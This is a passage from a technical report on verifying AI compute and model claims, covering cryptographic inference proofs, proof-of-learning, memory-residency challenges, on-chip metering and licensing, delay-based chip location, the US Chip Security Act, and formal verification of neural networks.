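FlashProve has proved inference for by far the largest model in the table, but Solberg notes that by default each proof checks only one token, the one that follows the 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the rule for stopping. However, each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

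Like FlashProve, Sable proves a whole-number version of the model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Test scores changed less, falling from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a mathematics test. A provider that wants its proofs to cover what customers receive would have to serve the whole-number version.

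Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, so proving every reply would be expensive. Proving a random sample would cost much less. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 300 proofs would cost about $19, and one processor core could check them in about an hour and a half. An auditor could therefore combine the sampling formula with cryptographic proofs, without needing the weights or a trusted cluster for reruns.

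A prover can also prove only part of each computation. Lim and Yong split a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five, which took 1,259 seconds on a server without GPUs. The first and last parts were compulsory, so only three were selected from the other 161. A single false part among those 161 would have had a 3/161 chance of being selected, or 1.9%.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies partial proofs to ordinary floating-point models, so the provider would not have to serve a whole-number version. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter limits require more samples and time. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and has not yet shown that the method works at the scale of FlashProve.

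Even a complete proof that the computation was performed doesn't identify the machine that performed it. This matters little to a customer, but it matters to an inspector trying to account for every chip in a building.

### Checking a training run

A developer might need to show that it trained a model on the data it declared and with no more computing power than a treaty allows. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for the related problem of proving who had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones, allowing for rounding differences. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a consistent record should take at least as much computation as training the model.

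Random sampling is weak here because a developer may need to falsify only one interval. The developer could train a model in secret, record a harmless training run, and then jump to the secret model's weights in a single interval. If the record has 10,000 intervals, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding the jump. In proof-of-learning, the verifier therefore checks the largest changes in the weights. An attacker can respond by splitting the jump into many changes, each small enough to fall within the tolerance, or by adding large legitimate changes so that the verifier checks those instead.

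In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues demonstrated forgeries by slightly altering training data so that a repeated training step would appear to lead to the weights they wanted. In 2023 several of the original designers, including Jia, published attacks that needed less computation and exploited the tolerance and the focus on large changes.

Under Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying limits on large training runs, chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training transcript, including the data, settings and checkpoints, that explained them. The inspectors would then repeat parts of the training. A transcript invented afterwards would fail unless its weights matched the saved hashes. The verifier would still have to trust the chips to record the hashes correctly.

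Checking would also require a lot of computation and storage. If a training run used 10,000 GPUs for 100 days and was divided into 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 300 of them would take 30,000 GPU-days, or 30 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar GPUs. Saving 10,000 checkpoints of a 400-billion-parameter model would take 8 petabytes at 16 bits per weight, not including the other values needed to resume training.

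Researchers have not yet solved the forgery problem. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research challenge. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving time for models with up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on artificial data on an A100 and adding up the results. Such estimates are useful for planning, but producing them is much easier than proving a real training run from start to finish.

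### Timing a chip's memory

A memory-residency challenge tests whether particular weights are in a chip's memory at a given moment. It relies on the chip reading its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from elsewhere. If the weights fill most of the memory, the chip has little room for a different large model.

Treat the weights as whole numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The verifier sends a fresh random seed, from which the chip generates multipliers *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. The chip must quickly return

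*s* = *r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*w*ₙ, modulo a large prime

The verifier knows the correct answer because it has a copy of the weights. The operator cannot compute *s* in advance because *s* depends on the new seed and every weight.

Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes of an H100's 80. The chip's memory has a peak speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. Fetching them from the host machine at 55 gigabytes a second would take nearly 1.3 seconds. With a deadline of 30 milliseconds, the chip could fetch at most

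55 GB/s × 0.03 s = 1.65 GB

so at least 68 of the 70 gigabytes must already be in its memory, assuming the weights cannot be compressed. To account for the other 10 gigabytes, the verifier can fill them with random data and include that data in the sum. These are calculations from peak speeds, so a real deadline would need testing on the chip in question.

The operator could still cheat by forwarding the seed to a second machine that holds the weights. The answer is a single number, so sending it back takes almost no time. The verifier therefore has to cut off outside connections during the test and challenge all the connected chips at once, each with a different seed. The verifier also needs a timing device on site, since long-distance network delays can exceed the deadline.

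A correct answer shows only that the chip held the weights at the moment of the test. Afterwards the operator could load another model in a second or two, so the verifier would have to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times. Each test also interrupts the service, because it takes up memory that the chip needs to process requests. The challenge can't show that the chip used the weights to produce its replies, so the verifier would still need to recompute a sample of those replies.

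| Method | What it proves | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | Sampled replies came from the declared weights and requests | One rerun per sample, on the same type of chip with reproducible software | Its own rerun machine, a random sample, and a complete list of workloads |
| TOPLOC | The declared model, run on the sampled text, gives values close to those the operator saved | About 8 bytes per token and one rerun per sample | The same, and a sound choice of thresholds |
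| DiFR's token check | Sampled tokens are close to what the declared model would choose with the shared seed | One rerun per sample and no extra data, but up to thousands of tokens for subtle changes | The same, and that the operator did not choose the seed to suit itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | By default, one token came from the fingerprinted whole-number model | 223 seconds on an H100 for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | The cryptography, the proof software and the source of the fingerprint |
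| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | A whole reply came from the fingerprinted whole-number model | 41–50 times the cost of inference | The same, but repeated proofs would leak closed weights |
| Proof-of-learning and training transcripts | Sampled stretches of training lead from one checkpoint to the next | Stored checkpoints and a trusted cluster for reruns | That nobody forged the data or hid changes within the tolerance, and for transcripts, the chip's own log |
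| Memory-residency challenge | Given weights occupied a chip's memory during the test | A brief interruption for each challenge | The timing device and the chip's isolation from outside help |

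## Added circuits for metering, licensing and locating chips

Reruns and proofs tell the regulator about work the operator declared, but they cannot show that the operator's chips did nothing else. In Gloria Z's example of a site with 10,000 GPUs, the operator could report honestly on 9,900 of them and hide the other 100. At 10^15 operations a second each, the hidden GPUs would reach the treaty threshold of 10^24 in

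10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Training rarely keeps GPUs at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same run would take about 290 days. Reaching 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act places extra duties on a model's developer, would take ten times as long or require ten times as many hidden GPUs.

To rule out such a run, an inspector needs to know where every chip is and how much work it did. Electricity use gives a rough indication, but 1% of the chips use only about 1% of the power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software can also recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to disguise the work. That is too inaccurate for this purpose. If 1% of the jobs at a site were hidden training runs, and the software was equally likely to miss a hidden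 run as to flag another job by mistake, about five in six of the jobs it flagged would be false alarms. Several researchers therefore propose putting the meter inside the chip or right next to it.

### Counters already on the chip

An H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and the data crossing its links. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to adapt these performance counters for governance, with extra logic that enforces a limit set by a licence. The chip would also have to keep its running total through restarts and sign it, together with a fresh challenge, using its attestation key, so that an inspector could rely on the count. The inspector could then compare the sum of all the chips' totals with the declared work.

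If the operator used 100 GPUs for a secret training run, each would report up to 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day with no declared job to explain them. The operator could hide the run better by spreading it over all 10,000 GPUs, using 1% of each one's capacity. The inspector would need to predict the operation count of the declared work to within 1% to notice this. The count also doesn't show whether the operations were training or inference.

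Chips on sale today already contain the counters, but the tamper-resistant version is only a proposal. Engineers designed the existing counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this design the cheapest of the three for metering and the weakest against an adversary. It may suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies. NVIDIA would have to change its confidential mode, which normally switches the counters off.

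### Petrie's security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block holds an allowance of operations and controls a minor but necessary part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit at manufacture, then adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the block generates a new number every time. An attacker also cannot steal a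 signing key from the chip, because the main design doesn't keep one there.

As with a prepaid electricity meter, the authoriser knows the maximum amount of computation each chip can have done, because it issued the allowance, but not what the chip computed. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work.

Petrie claims that the blocks would take up very little space. The largest component is the circuit that checks signatures, at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

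10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only transistors. It leaves out the wiring that carries random numbers and licences to and from 10,000 places on the chip, as well as the effect on timing. Each block slightly delays the data passing through it, and a delay on a critical path would force the whole chip to run more slowly. Petrie suggests placing the blocks where there is time to spare, and acknowledges that they could complicate the chip's physical layout.

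Petrie argues that the added circuit blocks are secure because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them without damaging the chip, and because the features of modern chips are too small for most circuit-editing tools to resolve. This argument holds for physical attacks, which the attacker must repeat on each block, but not for a design flaw shared by identical blocks or a stolen authoriser's key, which would unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs and using different keys for different batches of chips. An attacker might also find a way to run useful programs on parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the layout for ways to do this.

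The chips would need to send data out of the building regularly. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per renewal, which is consistent with a chip that has roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes. These amounts are small, but random numbers look like encrypted data, so a security officer couldn't easily tell whether someone was using the channel to smuggle out secrets.

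Petrie calculated the area figure by adding up the published sizes of existing components, and reports no simulation, layout or test chip of the design.

### The guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the checks in a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research funding agency ARIA. The guarantee processor observes the accelerator's data and instructions and checks them against rules that the agreed parties can update. It can then sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a given number of operations" without revealing the model or the exact count. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors and erases their secret keys if anyone breaks in.

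The guarantee processor needs data that the operator cannot falsify. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most robust version, in which everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock. The traffic between accelerators shows which ones are working together, which helps distinguish a huge training run from a small one. A single accelerator does much the same matrix multiplication in both.

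The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners, generates a session key and sends it to them encrypted. An accelerator outside the declared group never receives a key, so it can't take part. This would give an inspector the evidence about connections that the B300's attestation lacks.

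Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's arithmetic capacity this encryption would take if the GPU did it itself.

| Where the interlock sits | Data rate | Share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the host and wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

They would prefer dedicated encryption circuits. These calculations are rough and don't include the delay that the interlock adds to each transfer. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much an interlock would reduce performance.

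Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because another company could replace it without redesigning the accelerator. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, and NVIDIA's newer racks join 72 GPUs over NVLink. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, one such rack would reach 10^24 operations in about 161 days without sending intermediate results through a network card. The card could instead read the GPUs' memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such reads, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might fake them.

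### Counting operations across chips

A training run can use thousands of accelerators, so a count of its operations has to include the work done on all of them. Adding up the accelerators' totals as data moves between them would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B along with its total. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000.

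Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work has contributed to its data. The interlock attaches the whole log to everything it sends. An interlock that receives a log adds any new entries to its own, and where both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
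| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A now adds up its entries and gets 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would be about 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in training.

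The operator could try to hide operations from the count by bringing in results from elsewhere as if they were ordinary data. For example, the operator could stop a run just below the limit, save the weights and load them into a "new" run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock hash all incoming data and accept it only if an auditor had inspected it or the hash had been on record for perhaps three months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. But an AI service receives new requests from its users every second, so the interlock would have to let small amounts of unexplained data through and keep a tally of them.

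The method can also miss work that an accelerator does after its last message to the others, because they receive its count only when it sends them something. This can happen in modern training, where a model often makes many attempts at a problem and learns only from the good ones. The accelerator's own count includes the failed attempts, but if it sends nothing more, no other log will include them. To include that work, an inspector would need the full total from every chip, as with the performance counters.

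The interlock also depends on a correct count from its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, and power use as possible sources for this count. For stronger evidence, they suggest that the developer declare each operation and that the guarantee processor recompute a random part of the results. They think the processor would need about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, far more than the security processors on today's chips are built for.

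One flexHEG prototype exists, but it monitors the accelerator from outside through detailed power measurements. The interlock and the cross-chip count exist only as designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. FlexHEGs also cover only the chips that have them, so an inspector would still have to find the others.

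### Licences that expire

Petrie's blocks and the guarantee processor can both make a chip depend on a licence that someone has to renew. This is called offline licensing because the licence can arrive by any route, including a storage device carried in by hand. An expiring licence works even if a stolen chip is kept in a shielded room, where an "off" signal could not reach it, because the thief needs a renewal to keep the chip running.

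When the allowance in Petrie's design runs out, the blocks stop and the chip can no longer compute correctly. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor prevents the accelerator from running if the owner hasn't installed a required update within, for example, three months. A licence can also specify the oldest version of the rules the chip may run, which forces the owner to accept newer ones.

An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but if licences are very short, a network failure could halt a compliant data centre. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. If it measures time by counting its own processing cycles, an owner could leave chips idle for months and save up their permitted use for a secret training run.

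A simpler version would add licensing to existing accelerators through new firmware. The chip maker would have to sign that firmware, and an attacker might bypass it by disturbing the power supply while the chip checks the signature. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so even this version could require new chips. Petrie and Aarne point to a commercial precedent in Intel's Management Engine, a small processor inside many Intel CPUs that supports anti-theft features and the licensing of chip functions. Offline licensing of AI accelerators is still a proposal.

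The main political objection is that whoever signs the licences can switch off other people's computers. A country that bought such chips would give the signer power over its hospitals, banks and laboratories as well as its AI developers. The signer could refuse renewal during a trade dispute. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it.

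The usual reply is that several parties can share the decision. Petrie and Aarne describe a rule under which the chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties sign it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement for starting large training runs. If five parties share control and three must sign, no single party can approve a run or shut the chips down.

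Sharing signing authority works less well between two rivals. If either signature is enough, each state can license its own chips and the limit has no effect. If both are necessary, either state can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. When a renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it, so raising *k* to make approval stricter also makes it easier to switch chips off. Two rivals would need at least one more signer, and much would depend on which rival that signer supported.

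Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of service that nobody can revoke, so that an unlicensed chip would slow down instead of stopping. This would protect ordinary users from a hostile signer. But a generous minimum would leave enough computing power for forbidden work, and nobody could fix a security flaw in the minimum rules without the owners' cooperation.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

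A meter helps only if the inspector knows that the chip exists, and a licence is easier to enforce if nobody can quietly move the chip abroad. Both problems arise with smuggled chips. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers in time *t* is at most

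*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

away, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 150 kilometres. In ordinary optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance would usually be under 100 kilometres.

This method is precise enough for many export checks. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of it. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the method as harder to fool than the chip's own GPS report or its internet address.

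A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. As Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a dishonest host can always add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow answer proves very little, because a smuggled chip would produce slow answers or none, and so would a legally held chip behind a poor connection. The rules therefore have to make the owner responsible for obtaining a fast answer.

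A relay alone doesn't defeat the method. If a smuggler's computer in Singapore forwards each challenge to a chip in China, the signal still has to travel to China and back. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key, the computer in Singapore can sign the answer itself. Location checks therefore share the weaknesses of key storage described earlier. An adversary who takes over a landmark can also report false times.

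Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that private fibre and fast connections can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a danger for systems that estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, because a private line is faster than the estimate assumes. Using the speed of light in a vacuum instead removes the danger but makes the search area larger. The time the chip takes to sign enlarges the area further, because every millisecond of processing adds 150 kilometres to the radius.

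Alpay and Alpay tested how well delay measurements locate rented GPUs. For a machine in Bulgaria, measuring from the machine to 30 public landmarks left a region so large that it included Reykjavik. Measuring from many volunteer-run probes to the machine gave much better results. For a machine with a B200, 168 probes gave a location within 44 kilometres of the declared data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The closest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of it at the speed of light in fibre, or 118 at the speed of light in a vacuum. An older V100 had fewer probes nearby, and its result was within 270 kilometres.

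Their GPUs didn't offer signed attestation to the customer, so they identified each one by tiny differences in how long its parts take to read memory. They argue that this fingerprint stops a relay from answering for another GPU. The test doesn't fully support that claim, because the timed replies came from a network port on the host, not from the GPU. Scanning a whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds, too long for a reply due within a millisecond. A host could therefore have the network port in one city and the GPU in another. A signed reply from the chip would prevent this as long as the key stays on the chip.

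Location checks are closer to deployment than metering or licensing. Avellar and Grunewald report a basic working prototype on the H100 and estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks another $2.5–12.5 million a year. They also report that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's own servers, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. NVIDIA's announcement describes the software as opt-in, so honest owners could use it to demonstrate compliance, but smugglers wouldn't install it.

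A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot send a signed response, so someone still has to follow the paperwork and visit buildings. Replicas can fool those visitors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone. Requiring a signed response from each chip would have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This could catch an owner who has moved a chip abroad but kept its key at home, provided the deadline is too short to bring the chip back.

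### The US Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China through other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

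The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than its supporters' description of it. They say the bill requires location verification, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a chip security mechanism, and notes that signal-based location is only one of about four options from which the Commerce Department would choose. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) likewise reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary could waive some rules to protect US competitiveness.

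Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The replica servers in the Super Micro case support this argument.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would then have up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but not for chips that stay in the United States.

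## Proving or limiting a model's behaviour in hardware

Meters, licences and location checks control how much a chip computes and where it is. They do not address the last claim in the operator's promise, that the service will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Attested tests can only bound how often a model fails on requests like those in the test. A stronger claim would require a mathematical proof that covers every input, a chip that cannot run any other model, or a circuit that stops forbidden actions regardless of what the model outputs.

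### Bounding a network's output

A formal proof of behaviour needs a specification, which consists of a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. A verification tool then tries to show that

*f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*

where *f* is the network. Unlike a test, a proof deals with all the inputs in *X* at once, even if there are infinitely many.

Most of the networks that researchers have verified use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a tiny network whose input *x* lies between 0 and 2:

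*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose the specification requires *y* never to exceed 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each term separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. That range is too wide to prove the specification, even though it is true. The method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*, so ReLU(*x*) can reach 2 only when ReLU(*x* − 1) is 1.

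The tool can recover the true range by splitting the inputs at *x* = 1, where ReLU(*x* − 1) switches on, and keeping each term as a formula:

- For *x* from 0 to 1, *y* = *x* − 0 = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For *x* from 1 to 2, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

So *y* always lies between 0 and 1. Proving this takes the formulas as well as the splitting, because the two *x*'s cancel in the formulas, while separate ranges for *x* from 1 to 2 still allow *y* to reach 2.

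### Why the number of cases grows

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools avoid most of these by first computing rough bounds for a large region and splitting it only if the bounds are too loose. This often works well, but no known method always avoids the exponential growth.

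There is good reason to doubt that any method can always verify a neural network quickly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a large family for which a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

The link to the other problems comes from the fact that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle contains the condition "A or B or not C", and let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

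ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding one such term for each condition gives a total that is zero only when every condition holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Asking whether the network can output zero is now the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

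Typical cases are easier than the worst case, however. An annual competition for verification tools includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

### What the tools can handle

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, either by proving that the specification holds or by finding an input that violates it. The problems vary greatly in size and difficulty.

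| Network | Parameters | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 in each of 45 networks | Ten rules about the advice | Three tools settled all 186 problems |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | α,β-CROWN proved 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 |
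| safeNLP, two sentence classifiers | About 4,000 each | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the right label | Two tools proved 418 and refuted 662 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas each problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but each of the 18 proofs covers only small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel, and implies nothing about any other image. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. This set was harder than an unfiltered one because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it,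 had removed the images that a basic method could verify easily.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is somewhat suspect because ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, and this set excludes most of the cases that could expose a false proof.

Language models are much further off. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A 400-billion-parameter model is more than 3,000 times larger. The method checks whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers representing a prompt change very slightly. The changes are so small that the region checked probably contains no other prompt. The method also multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by trial. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed all the false certificates in the sample, but cut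 the share of cases certified at one setting from 54% to 40%. A safety factor that works on a sample provides good evidence, but not a proof.

Even a correct proof may not hold on a chip, because many tools model exact arithmetic while chips round their results. On one competition's 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 specifications and refuted 16, but two other tools refuted 17. At least one specification was therefore both "proved" and "refuted", and no tool lost points. The competition's rules allow for this because a counterexample very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on how the computer rounds. A regulator would want the proof to use exactly the same arithmetic as the chip.

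The tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 received at least one penalty in the main track. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Nobody has a specification of harm

Someone has to write down *Y* before any tool, however fast, can verify the operator's promise. This is feasible for ACAS Xu because its networks take five numbers describing two aircraft and score each of five pieces of advice, so engineers can state the rules as inequalities. One of the original rules is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict.

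No one has such inequalities for "harmful" text. The specification would have to classify every possible reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and the text alone is often not enough to decide. Instructions for growing a bacterium may help a vaccine laboratory or a weapons maker. Someone can also ask for ten harmless pieces of information in ten conversations and then combine them into something harmful. A mathematical specification would also have to classify replies on which experts may disagree.

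An obvious substitute is a second network that scores replies for harm. The tool could then try to prove that the score always stays below a limit. The competition includes an example of this approach from another field, in which one network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The tools try to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. A successful proof shows that the two networks agree, but the vehicle in the picture could still be at the wrong distance. A proof about a harm score would have the same weakness, since the model could produce dangerous text that the scoring network rates as safe.

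safeNLP comes closest to a specification for a chatbot. It concerns people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and medical questions that a chatbot could answer dangerously. Its designers took each sentence, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those points. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right label to every point in the box.

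The best tools settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each, and 61% of the specifications were false. But a point that breaks the specification may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. A regulator could accept such a filter as one layer of protection if it understands that the guarantee covers boxes of numbers rather than meanings.

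Some researchers hope to make language models themselves easier to reason about. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for systematic correspondences between types of transformer and the simpler abstract machines of formal language theory. Translating a transformer into such a machine would make *f* easier to analyse, but someone would still have to supply *Y*.

### Checking a proof that somebody else found

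In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements. They accept that finding the proofs may be too hard for people and expect AI to do it. Nobody would need to trust the AI that found a proof, because checking one is mechanical. Hardware could check the proofs and block any program without a valid one.

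Such a chip would store the specification and a proof checker. The operator would supply a program, including its weights, and a proof. The chip would hash the program, confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and confirm that the last step states that the program with that hash meets the specification. The program would start only if both checks passed. The proof would replace the authoriser's signature that Petrie's security blocks need. The checker can be small, since one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes a few hundred lines of code.

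For the two-term network above, the proof would consist of the split at *x* = 1 and the two formulas, and the chip would only need to confirm them. A counterexample is always short because it is a single input, but a proof that none exists may need an entry for every case. If 40 ReLUs each require a split, there are 2^40 cases, or about 1.1 trillion, and a chip checking a million a second would need almost 13 days. Checking a proof avoids the work of searching for it, but still takes time in proportion to the proof's length.

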